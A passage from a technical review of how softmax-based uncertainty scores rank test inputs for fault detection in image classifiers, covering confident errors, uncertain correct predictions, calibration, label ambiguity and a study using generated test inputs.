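The harm to a tester with a small budget may be less than the AUROC suggests. Zhu and colleagues also report how many wrong predictions remain above a confidence threshold that 95% of the correct ones pass. By these figures, a tester who starts with the least confident input and stops after labelling 5% of the correctly classified ones would find 55% of the faults with ordinary training, 54% with focal loss, 55% with label smoothing and 59% with mixup. Mixup was at least slightly ahead of ordinary training on this measure for all four CIFAR-10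 networks, although some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Much of the drop in AUROC must therefore come from more confident inputs, which a tester with few labels never reaches but which matter to someone who also wants to find the confident errors.

Other researchers disagree about how general the problem is. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) argues that with proper techniques, calibration can help to detect failures in certain tasks. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) again finds that popular calibration methods often do harm, including on ImageNet, as do methods designed to recognize inputs unlike the training data. These positions are compatible because changing how a network is trained changes what it learns, which can move its mistakes up or down the ranking regardless of the effect on the ECE. Zhu and colleagues themselves improved both calibration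 and ranking by steering training towards flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes hardly raise the loss, but a tester can't infer a better ranking from a lower ECE.

### The limit on scores that use only the output

The single-pass scores depend only on the softmax vector, so two inputs that produce the same vector get the same score, even if the network misclassified only one of them. Suppose a digit classifier produces the same vector for an image of a 4 and an image of a 9, with 0.98 for the class 4. No score computed from that vector can rank the misclassified 9 as more uncertain than the 4.

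Feng and colleagues say that different inputs are unlikely to have exactly the same output vector, and count this as an advantage over neuron coverage, which often gives many inputs the same value. A DeepGini ranking therefore has few ties. However, two inputs with almost the same vector get almost the same score, and the tiny difference that decides their order may be unrelated to which one is misclassified.

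The best that any score of this kind can do is to rank each input by the error rate among all inputs with the same output:

$$s^*(p) = P(\text{the prediction is wrong} \mid \text{the output is } p)$$

The order of inputs with the same output vector is arbitrary, whatever uncertainty formula the tester uses. If the 9,000 confident inputs in the example all had the same vector, labelling 1,000 of them would find an average of 5 more faults for a calibrated network and 20 for an overconfident one. In the overconfident case, the tester would have to label about 4,500 of them to find half of the 180 hidden faults.

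The usual scores still leave some room for improvement below this limit because they ignore which class the network predicted. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposes a separate threshold for each class to compensate for errors in the estimated probabilities. If a network is overconfident when it predicts 4 but not when it predicts 7, a tester who knew this could label some of the moderately confident 4s before the equally confident 7s. But the tester would need labels to learn this, including labels for inputs that the uncertainty ranking would leave out. Even then, the tester could not use the thresholds to separate a real 4 from a 9 with the same output.

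Monte Carlo dropout can distinguish between two inputs that have the same ordinary output, because its altered copies of the network may give different predictions for one and the same prediction for the other. This sometimes improves fault detection. On MNIST with corrupted images, Weiss and Tonella measured an APFD of 90.59% for dropout and 88.09% for the plain softmax score, although dropout did much worse on the film reviews. But dropout has a similar limit. If a misclassified 9 looks so much like the 4s in the training data that every altered copy also predicts a 4, its variation ratio is 0, the same as for an ordinary 4 that the network classified correctly.

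## Inputs that are misclassified with low uncertainty

A confident error is a test input that the network misclassifies with low uncertainty, such as an image of a 9 that it classifies as a 4 with a confidence of 0.98. Ranking inputs from most to least uncertain puts confident errors near the bottom, so the labelling budget usually runs out before they are labelled.

Low uncertainty has to be defined by a threshold, and no single value suits every network. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on making classifiers harder to copy, measured the confidence of several well-trained image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the predictions had a confidence above 0.99999. The median gap between the two largest raw outputs was 14.4, and the tenth percentile was 3.9. If one other class holds all the remaining probability, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. A CIFAR-10 image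 at 0.99 would then be close to the most uncertain tenth of the test set, so a tester with a moderate labelling budget might well label it. On CIFAR-100 the median gap was 5.5, so an image at 0.99 would be nearer the middle of the uncertainty ranking.

A tester cares about an error's position in the uncertainty ranking. An operator whose system accepts every prediction with confidence above 0.95 cares about the errors above that threshold, whatever their rank. The same mistake can therefore count as a confident error for only one of them.

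### Expected and excess errors

A calibrated network makes some confident errors, and an overconfident one makes more. Take the $n$ inputs above some threshold, and let $\bar{c}$ be their average confidence and $a$ the network's accuracy on them. The number of errors is

$$n(1-a) = n(1-\bar{c}) + n(\bar{c}-a)$$

The term $n(1-\bar{c})$ is the number of expected errors, meaning those the network would make if its confidence were calibrated. The term $n(\bar{c}-a)$ is the number of excess errors due to overconfidence. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, the overconfident network's 180 missed faults consist of 45 expected errors and 135 excess errors.

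The same arithmetic applies to a real network. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10. Its mean confidence on 1,000 held-out images was 0.981, which implies 19 errors, but it made 76. Three quarters of its errors were therefore beyond the number its confidence implied, although this count covers all 1,000 images and not only the ones it classified confidently.

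The split between expected and excess errors applies to groups of inputs, so a single error, such as a misread 9, can't be assigned to the excess. The split also depends on the network's confidence, so recalibrating the network can turn excess errors into expected ones without correcting any of them. The distinction is most useful for estimating how many faults remain, because the expected number can be calculated from the network's outputs alone, while the excess requires labels from the confident group.

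The excess can also be negative. Guo and colleagues note that perfect calibration is impossible in practice, so some gap in either direction is normal. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several recent networks are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.094. If its confidence was too low throughout, that confidence implied about 232 errors per 1,000 images, but the network made 138. Such a network still makes confident errors, but fewer than its confidence suggests.

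### Related kinds of input

Confident errors partly overlap with out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. For example, a digit classifier can be very confident about an image of random noise, but the image has no correct digit, so the prediction cannot count as a fault. A badly blurred 7 does have a correct label, and the network may well get it right. A confident error can also occur on an input that looks entirely ordinary.

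Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, provide evidence that finding errors and finding unfamiliar inputs are different tasks. They took methods designed to recognize out-of-distribution inputs, many of which measure how far an input lies from the training data inside the network, and used them to rank a network's errors. They tested these methods on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, which included corrupted images, difficult natural photographs and artistic renditions. On one image transformer, two of the distance measures had average AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.42, no better than a random order, while the maximum softmax probability reached 0.85. The distance measures did better on other networks, but in the three networks that Shin and Kim report in detail, none of the methods designed for unfamiliar inputs beat the maximum softmax probability on average.

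In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) call adversarial examples a problem related to, but different from, unjustified confidence. A successful adversarial example is always misclassified, but the network's confidence in the wrong class depends on when the attack stops.

When a test item is mislabelled, the test may count a correct prediction as a fault. If the network's uncertainty was low, the item looks like a confident error until someone rechecks the label.

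### Unknown unknowns and remote bugs

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls inputs that a model misclassifies with low uncertainty "unknown unknowns", a phrase borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld. Its example is a firm that uses a model to scan web pages for hate speech, so that advertisements don't appear beside it. When the model is unsure about a page, the page is a known unknown, because the firm knows that it doesn't know the right label. A hateful page that the model confidently labels harmless is an unknown unknown. The firm will probably never discover the error, because nothing in the ordinary running of the system reveals the true label. Missed credit card fraud, by contrast, is eventually discovered because the customer complains.

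Attenberg and colleagues point out that most methods for choosing which cases to label select those where the model is least certain, and so "look exactly where we don't want to look". Random checks avoid this bias but are slow when the important class is rare. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the model is right on 95% of both kinds of page, a checker would have to read about 20,000 pages, including about 1,000 harmless ones that the model had flagged, to find one hateful page that the model had passed as harmless. Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid people to hunt for such cases.

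Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the same gap in a routine labelling process. A person checks whether a photograph shows a cat only when the model is unsure, so confident mistakes go unchecked. However, it also notes that confidence correlates with performance.

In the literature on testing neural networks, "remote bugs" are misclassified inputs that lie far from the decision boundary, well inside the region of the wrong class, where the network usually has high confidence. *TestRank* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with a two-class classifier and contrasts them with misclassified inputs close to the boundary, which existing methods look for. Li and colleagues suggest limited model capacity and insufficient training data as causes of remote bugs, and argue that a method based only on distance to the boundary can never reveal all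 the faults.

The two names usually refer to the same inputs, but one is based on confidence and the other on distance from the decision boundary. Confidence depends on the gap between the network's raw outputs, and if those outputs change steeply, the gap can become large a short way past the boundary. An adversarial example may therefore be an unknown unknown, with a confidence near 1, without being remote, because it differs from a correctly classified image by a barely visible amount and so is close to the boundary in terms of pixels.

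### Training that keeps raising confidence

One cause of confident errors is the incentive, noted earlier, to keep raising confidence once the network fits its training examples. With two classes, let $m$ be the gap between the raw output of the correct class and that of the wrong one. The loss on a training example is

$$-\ln p = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

which gets smaller as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. When all the gaps are positive, the network can therefore reduce the loss by multiplying all its raw outputs by some factor. If it triples them, an example with a gap of 2 moves to a gap of 6. Its probability rises from 0.88 to 0.9975 and its loss falls from 0.127 to 0.0025. No prediction has changed.

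The same multiplication also raises the network's confidence on inputs it misclassifies. If the wrong class leads by 2 on a test image, the confidence is 0.88 before the change and 0.9975 after it. Training cannot correct this, because the test image is not in the training data.

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) shows this happening in a 50-layer network by sorting the training examples into 25 confidence bins at several points during training. By epoch 300 the network classified all of them correctly, but further training still moved examples from lower bins into the highest. After such training, Gogulapati's network had a final training loss of 0.0068, equivalent to giving the correct label a typical probability of about 99.3%, but its accuracy on the test set was 92.92%.

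This mechanism explains the excess better than it explains the ranking. Tripling every raw output is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 1/3$, so with two classes it does not change the ranking. Real training does more than multiply outputs by a constant. But for an error to rank below most correct predictions in uncertainty, the gap in favour of the wrong class must usually be large compared with the gaps in the network's other predictions, and that needs some further cause.

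### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of network becomes more confident the further an input is from the training data. ReLU networks use an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw outputs are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The argument then has three steps:

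1. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
2. In that region, the raw output for class $k$ is $\alpha (V_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $V_k$ is the row of $V$ for that class. The gap between two classes grows in proportion to $\alpha$, unless both have the same slope.
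3. The softmax probability of the class with the steepest slope therefore approaches 1.

For example, suppose the two raw outputs in the last region are $3\alpha + 1$ and $2\alpha + 5$. At $\alpha = 4$ both are 13, so the confidence in each class is 0.5. At $\alpha = 10$ they are 31 and 25, and the confidence in the first class is 0.9975, even though no training example is nearby. The theorem requires only that no region has two classes with identical rows in $V$. Hein and colleagues consider this condition hard to violate in a normally trained network.

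Dividing the outputs by a temperature does not prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit, only more slowly. Rejecting predictions with low confidence does not help either. However, not all classifiers behave this way. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

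The theorem has limited relevance to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and cannot be scaled up indefinitely. An input far outside the training data may also have no correct class, in which case it cannot be a fault. The problem is more realistic for inputs that are moderately unfamiliar but still have a true label. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* illustrates this with two crescent-shaped clouds of points, one for each class, and a test set that includes shifted points. A score based on closeness to the boundary between the classes assigned low uncertainty to areas far from it, even where there was no training data.

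### Misleading cues and missing subgroups

Some confident errors occur on inputs that resemble training data from the wrong class. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs whose training data contain black dogs, white cats and brown cats. The data also record nose shape, eye shape and whiskers, but colour alone separates the two classes, so a model can classify every training example correctly without using the other features. Such a model labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

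The confidence is reasonable given the training data, in which every white animal was a cat. A validation set from the same collection would also have no white dogs, so the model would appear well calibrated on it. The model makes more errors than its confidence implies only later, when it is given white dogs. If it assigns "cat" a probability of 0.999 for each of 1,000 white animals and 50 of them are dogs, it makes 50 errors instead of the expected one.

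Lakkaraju and colleagues use the example as an illustration and did not run it as an experiment. They draw two assumptions from it. The first is that confident errors caused by biased training data should be concentrated in particular groups, such as all white dogs, rather than scattered at random. The second is that the recorded features should be able to describe these groups. They can in this example, because whiskers distinguish a white dog from a white cat even though the model did not use them. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that no search method could do better than blind guessing without the second assumption. Attenberg and colleagues offer some support for the first, reporting that the cases their workers found seemed to form coherent areas that the model had missed, rather than just isolated oddities.

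Methods that look for unfamiliar inputs may also miss a white dog if the features the model has learned make it a typical cat. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their detector cannot find an error when the input is truly typical of the wrong class. They think only some errors under natural shift are of this kind, because the detector still improved on the softmax score for ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, many of which show some sign of being unusual.

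### Altered inputs and wrong labels

Adversarial inputs usually get high uncertainty scores because the attack stops soon after the prediction changes, but an attacker can continue until the network is confident in the wrong class. For example, an image of a 4 might start with a gap of 4 in favour of the correct class, and each small alteration might reduce the gap by 0.5. After nine steps, the network classifies it as a 9 with a confidence of 0.62, and an uncertainty ranking would probably find it. After twenty steps, the confidence is 0.9975. Hein and colleagues used a similar procedure on noise images, taking 200 small steps to maximise the confidence in any class while changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

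If a network classifies an altered image of a 4 as a 9, the classification is an error only if people still read the image as a 4, since the alterations may have turned it into a 9. This distinction matters because researchers also produce confident errors deliberately to test fault detection methods.

When a reference label is wrong, a correct and confident prediction can be counted as a confident error. Attenberg and colleagues faced a similar problem when they paid workers to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. A significant number of workers submitted random pages and wrongly insisted that the classifier had made a mistake. If the researchers had accepted these answers as true labels, every such page would have counted as an error, and the pages on which the classifier was most certain would have looked like the most serious failures. They used trusted judges to check the submissions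 before paying for them.

Accidental labeling mistakes in a test set have the same effect. A good network will usually predict a different class from the wrong label, often with high confidence, so mislabeled inputs often look like confident errors. The rarer real confident errors are, the larger the share of apparent ones that can come from wrong labels.

### How common confident errors are

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to count confident errors directly. Most report an AUROC or a calibration error, which summarize the whole test set and say little about its most confident part. Gogulapati's counts are the clearest exception. The network misclassified 708 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and sorting the images by maximum softmax probability distributes the errors as follows:

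| Part of the ranking | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 5,000 images | 8 | 0.16% |
| Next 2,000 | 35 | 1.8% |
| Next 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |
| Next 1,000 | 185 | 18.5% |
| Least confident 1,000 | 425 | 42.5% |

A tester who labels the 1,000 least confident images finds 60% of the errors and misses 283. About two thirds of the missed errors are among the next 1,000 images, so labeling those too would find them. Highly confident errors are very rare by this measure, with only 8 in the more confident half of the images. Even 8 could be too high, since one wrong reference label in 625 would account for all of them. These counts come from a single training run on clean images, and a harder data set could give different results.

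These results seem to conflict with an earlier measurement. In a histogram of confidence for a CIFAR-10 classifier, Li and colleagues found most of the misclassified images at high confidence, mixed with correctly classified ones. Dropout uncertainty gave a similar result. The networks differ, but the two results may also be compatible. A histogram over the range from 0 to 1 puts confidences of 0.99 and 0.99999 in the same bar, while a ranking separates them. If more than half of all predictions exceed 0.99999, as *ADS-C* found for its classifier, an error at 0.99 is in the tallest bar but still ranks among the more uncertain inputs. It is also unclear exactly what the histogram shows, because the formula Li and colleagues give for confidence is Gini impurity, which is high when the network is unsure.

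*CropCop* (2026) reports error counts by confidence for a model that sorts plant photographs into 120 classes. A compressed version of the model made 82 errors with confidence above 0.95, of which 18 were above 0.99 and none above 0.999. With a threshold that accepted about 95% of the test images, one in 300 accepted predictions was wrong. According to the paper, its calibration figures describe this fixed test collection, not performance when the images change.

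Errors are also harder to pick out among confident predictions. *RAT* (2025) compared several scores on only the inputs above a confidence threshold, and all of them separated errors from correct predictions less well than on the full test set.

Changes in the data probably make confident errors more common, though most of the evidence is indirect. Hekler and colleagues found that shifted data raised confidence relative to accuracy in every type of network they tested. Older networks, which were already overconfident, became extremely so. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, the older networks' calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The calibration error of recent, underconfident networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, because their accuracy dropped closer to their confidence.

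Recalibrating a network on ordinary data can remove this margin of safety. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that after temperature scaling, calibration error increased under shift for every model. In the newer study, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of one recent network, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of image corruption. This is presumably because temperature scaling corrects underconfidence by raising every confidence, and it still raises them when accuracy drops.

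Shin and Kim's results suggest that the ranking may suffer less than the calibration. For their main image transformer, the AUROC of the softmax score was 0.878 on ordinary ImageNet images and averaged 0.854 on the shifted ones. Even with a similar AUROC, the network can make many more confident errors on shifted images because it makes more errors overall.

*TrustAgent-RFF* (2026) provides the only direct count of high-confidence errors on data collected under conditions unlike those in training. It studied networks that identify a radio transmitter from its signal. Of the predictions above the confidence threshold, 39.6% were wrong, which is far worse than any of the results for photographs. Raising the threshold often reduced the number of errors mainly by rejecting more predictions. In one signal collection, most of the high-confidence predictions were wrong.

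## Inputs that are classified correctly with high uncertainty

An uncertain correct input is a test input that the network classifies correctly but with high uncertainty. For example, a digit classifier might give a legible 4 a probability of 0.55 for the class 4 and 0.40 for the class 9. An uncertainty ranking puts this image near the top, so a labeller checks it and confirms that it is a 4. The tester has then spent effort on labelling without finding a fault. *MetaSel* (2025) lists low probabilities for correct predictions among the known weaknesses of softmax-based scores.

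As with confident errors, "high uncertainty" can be defined by rank or by a fixed threshold. *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses thresholds. On data sets with ten classes, it requires a confidence of at most 0.5 and a lead of at most 0.01 over the second most likely class. On CIFAR-100 it requires a confidence of at most 0.1, so the probability must be spread over at least ten classes. A calibrated network would be right on at most one in ten such predictions, so natural examples should be rare. Hu and colleagues made theirs by altering images. In an ordinary test set, most inputs that are uncertain but correctly classified are probably much less extreme.

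### What they cost

Even a perfectly calibrated network classifies some inputs correctly with high uncertainty. If it classifies 100 inputs with a confidence of 0.6, it is right on about 60 of them, so about 60 of the 100 labels reveal no fault, and finding each fault takes about 2.5 labels. This is still far fewer than the 20 labels per fault that random selection needs if the network misclassifies 5% of its inputs.

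An underconfident network wastes more labels. If it is right on 80 of the 100 inputs, finding each fault takes five labels on average. It makes 20 more correct predictions than its confidence implies, whereas an overconfident network makes more errors than its confidence implies.

Hu and colleagues' results on unaltered test sets show how many labels this uses up in practice. They labelled 10% of each test set, which is 1,000 images for the sets below. Multiplying DeepGini's test relative coverage by the number of faults it could have found gives these approximate counts:

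| Test set and network | Faults in 10,000 images | Faults found | Labels without a fault | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 113 | 107 | 893 | 887 |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet-20 | 415 | 303 | 697 | 585 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 861 | 465 | 535 | 139 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1,256 | 540 | 460 | 0 |

On MNIST, almost all of the 893 labels that went to correctly classified images were unavoidable, because the budget was nearly nine times the number of faults. CIFAR-10 had enough faults to fill most or all of the budget, but about half of the labels still went to correctly classified images. Similarly, 575 of the 1,000 least confident predictions from Gogulapati's network were correct.

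### Why a correct prediction can be uncertain

Some inputs are ambiguous even to people. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being its label. They took the 300 MNIST test images with the highest entropy and picked the 18 that looked most ambiguous to them. Some of the other 282 were not valid digits, and others were clear digits that the network was uncertain about. By this count, at most 6% of the most uncertain images were ambiguous, although the judgement was subjective and handwritten digits are a simple case.

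Photographs seem to be different. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight networks with CIFAR-10H, in which 51 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. The networks disagreed on 16.5% of the images, and the paper's figures imply that people also disagreed on about 84% of those. On FER+, a set of facial expression images, the share was 88%. However, people disagreed on 64% of all the images in CIFAR-10H and 72% in FER+, so human disagreement was only moderately more likely when the networks disagreed. A single careless vote out of 51 also counts as disagreement, which probably makes many clear photographs look ambiguous.

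A clear input can also lie near the decision boundary. Weiss and colleagues stress that the boundary depends on the particular model, whereas ambiguity is a property of the classification problem. If a network's boundary between 4s and 9s is slightly misplaced, the network misclassifies some clear 4s and classifies others correctly with low confidence. Li and colleagues note that a well-trained classifier correctly classifies most inputs near its boundary. Many correct predictions in their CIFAR-10 experiment also had high dropout uncertainty, so switching to dropout does not eliminate such cases.

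Training can make a network underconfident. With $K$ classes, label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and gives every other class $\alpha/K$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the target is 0.91, so a network that fits it exactly has a confidence of 0.91 even on images it always gets right. If smoothing lowered every confidence without changing their order, a tester who checks a fixed number of the least confident inputs would still select the same ones.

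But Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, show that it affects correct predictions most. Compared with ordinary training, their loss function implies an extra downward push on the raw output of the predicted class equal to

$$\alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{K} - P_{\text{error}}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. In the ten-class example, the push is 0.09 when the prediction is sure to be right and 0.04 when it is as likely wrong as right. Correct predictions therefore move up the uncertainty ranking relative to faults. In Xia and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, keeping the error rate among accepted predictions to 1% meant rejecting nearly every image if the network had trained with smoothing.

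*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that label smoothing improved the calibration of networks that would otherwise have been overconfident, so smoothing does not always make a network underconfident overall.

Similar classes are another source of uncertainty. *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration* (2020) points out that some classes are more alike than others. CIFAR-100 has five kinds of tree, and a network might give a photograph of a maple 0.6 for maple and 0.1 for each of the other four. As in the earlier three-class example, DeepGini would select this image before one with probability split evenly between two classes, even though the second image is more likely to be misclassified if both outputs are calibrated. This may be rare with accurate networks, since *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* assumes that their probability is typically concentrated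 on the top two classes.

### Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty of the model

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty behind these cases. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty arises when classes overlap. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a digit that looks between a 1 and a 7. More training data would not settle which digit it is. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, and suitable training data can reduce it.

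A softmax score mixes the two. An output of (0.5, 0.5) may mean that such images really are 1s half the time, or that the network has seen too few of them to place its boundary well. Training several networks gives some evidence about which it is. If $p^{(m)}$ is the output of network $m$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average output of all $M$ networks, the disagreement among them is

$$D = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)})$$

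where $H$ is entropy. Suppose two networks both output (0.5, 0.5). The average has an entropy of 0.693, each network has the same entropy, and $D$ is 0, which suggests data uncertainty. If one network outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average is again (0.5, 0.5), but each network's entropy is only 0.056. Now $D$ is 0.637, and most of the uncertainty is about which model is right.

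The softmax entropy for an input depends on the particular network as well as the input. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) trained 30 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and ran them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The distribution of softmax entropy varied considerably between networks.

Softmax scores are better at detecting data uncertainty than model uncertainty. Weiss and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, on two classes at a time and then generating images from points between the classes. They avoided the existing Ambiguous-MNIST set partly because its makers had filtered the images using a classifier's uncertainty, which would favour similar scores. The maximum softmax probability separated ambiguous digits from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but reached only 0.78 for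 corrupted digits. One method based on distance from the training data showed the reverse pattern, with 0.48 for ambiguous digits and 0.87 for corrupted ones.

The networks in that comparison had trained on ambiguous images, which probably helped the softmax scores. On the ambiguous digits, networks trained only on ordinary images had an average entropy of 0.73, compared with 1.22 for those trained on ambiguous images. Singh and Pakrashi, whose networks trained on a single label per image, found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a network's uncertainty and human disagreement. Testers therefore can't assume that the inputs an ordinarily trained network is most uncertain about are the ones people find ambiguous.

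### When two labels are defensible

Suppose 70% of annotators would call a blurry photograph a cat and 30% would call it a dog. Whether the network's prediction is a fault depends on how the tester obtains the true label. For 100 such photographs, the expected number of faults is:

| Source of the true label | Network predicts "cat" | Network predicts "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of many annotators | 0 | 100 |
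| One annotator per photograph | 30 | 70 |
| Either label accepted | 0 | 0 |

The people who design the labelling procedure therefore decide what counts as a fault, perhaps without intending to. With one annotator per photograph, a network that predicts "cat" for 100 photographs with a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but has 30 faults. If the labels are majority votes instead, all of its predictions are correct and it looks underconfident.

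Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected this apparent underconfidence in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They built an artificial data set with two clear groups of points and an ambiguous one, whose labels were split 70 to 30, and trained a small network on the majority labels. Temperature scaling with the majority labels raised the network's confidence and reduced its calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its calibration error against labels drawn from the full 70–30 split rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. A tester who relies on the corrected confidence would therefore underestimate how often people will disagree with the network.

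Another option is to exclude ambiguous inputs when counting errors. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) examined pairs of images and labels that people had submitted to a challenge. It found no clear human verdict on 38% of them and measured the errors of six models only on the rest. All six models were wrong on 710 of the 6,564 clear pairs. An error on a clear pair is much stronger evidence of a defect than a wrong guess between two defensible labels.

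Ambiguous inputs can create many apparent faults. On the ambiguous digits that Weiss and colleagues generated, networks trained on similar images predicted the assigned label only 53% of the time, but that label was among their top two classes 98% of the time. Most of these apparent faults occurred because the labels were sampled at random, so no classifier could have avoided them all.

For a tester looking for defects, the most sensible rule is probably to count a fault only when annotators would reject the predicted label, and to report ambiguous inputs separately. To estimate how often individual users will disagree with the system, it is more suitable to use one randomly chosen annotator per input. Recognizing ambiguity takes more than one label, and even three can miss it. Three annotators would all agree on the cat-or-dog photograph 37% of the time ($0.7^3 + 0.3^3$), making it look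 clear.

### Whether the labels help with retraining

Labeling a correctly classified input reveals no fault, but training on it may still improve the network. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct class's raw output has a magnitude of one minus that class's predicted probability. A correctly classified input at 0.6 therefore produces a gradient of magnitude 0.4, 40 times that of an input at 0.99. If the input is a clear 4 near a misplaced decision boundary, training on it helps move the boundary toward its correct position, which can also correct some 4s that the network misclassifies.

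The argument fails for ambiguous inputs. Suppose 60% of annotators label an image a 4 and the rest label it a 9, and the network gives the 4 a probability of 0.6. Each label of 4 pushes the network's raw output for 4 up by 0.4, and each label of 9 pushes it down by 0.6, so the average push is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$. Training on the majority label would keep pushing that output up, but this would make the network more confident than the annotators' votes justify.

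Weiss and colleagues therefore recommend giving ambiguous inputs high priority in testing, where they are likely to be misclassified, but lowest priority or none when choosing training data. Their results fit this advice. Adding ambiguous images to the training data changed accuracy on ordinary digits from 97.42% to 96.98%, and on ordinary clothing images from 88.37% to 88.43%. The added images did teach the networks to recognize ambiguity, which is useful if the system can report two possible answers or pass the case to a person.

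Ma and colleagues report that labelling uncertain inputs and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 80% more than random selection on one data set and up to 29% more on the other. But their selections included misclassified inputs as well as correctly classified ones, so the gain may have come mainly from the misclassified inputs. Hu and colleagues found that retraining often reduced accuracy when they added artificial inputs that were classified correctly but with high uncertainty. Labelling is most likely to be worthwhile when the inputs are clear to people and resemble those the system will receive in use.

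## What the two kinds of input do to fault detection and retraining

Most of the evidence on how much harm the two kinds of input do comes from one experiment. Hu and colleagues generated large numbers of uncertain correct inputs and confident errors, added them to ordinary test sets, and measured how many faults each selection method still found. The uncertain correct inputs used up most of the labelling budget, and the methods missed almost all the confident errors. Retraining also helped less when either kind was present, but the size of all these effects depends heavily on how many inputs Hu and colleagues added and how they measured success.

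### How Hu and colleagues set up the experiment

The experiments used two networks trained on each of five image datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. The networks' accuracy ranged from 72% to 99%. The 10% labelling budget came to 1,000 images, or 1,263 for the traffic signs.

The study compared random selection with eight methods. DeepGini, maximum probability, Monte Carlo dropout, MCP and adaptive test selection (ATS) all use the network's predictions, and ATS also aims for a varied selection. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) compares the network's internal response to an input with its responses to the training data. TestRank and PRIMA each train a second model to detect faults.

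To make the extra images, Hu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidates over many rounds:

1. Start with 200 candidates made from a labelled test image.
2. If any candidate meets the conditions for the desired kind of input, return it.
3. Otherwise keep the best candidate, and make new ones by mixing pixels from other good candidates.
4. Alter the new candidates by changing their contrast or brightness or adding blur or noise, within a limit on how far any pixel may change.
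5. Repeat for up to 200 rounds.

To produce an uncertain correct input, the algorithm favored candidates with low confidence and a small lead over the second most likely class, and it stopped once both met the thresholds given earlier. To produce a confident error, it first raised the probability of the second most likely class until that class overtook the correct one. It then raised the network's confidence in the wrong class until that confidence exceeded 0.95, or 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

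Hu and colleagues then added as many generated images as the tester could label within the budget, so a test set of 10,000 images grew to 11,000 while the budget stayed at 1,000. They tested the two kinds of input separately. The table shows the average test relative coverage (TRC) over the ten networks, and its last column shows the share of the added confident errors that each method found.

| Method | TRC, original images | TRC with uncertain correct inputs | TRC with confident errors | Added confident errors found |
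|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0% |
| ATS | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1% |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 9% |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 7% |
| MCP | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 5% |
| TestRank | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 14% |
| Random selection | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 9% |

On the original images, DeepGini and maximum probability were among the three best methods for every network. This agrees with Weiss and Tonella's finding that the simple scores are hard to beat.

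### Uncertain correct inputs push faults out of the budget

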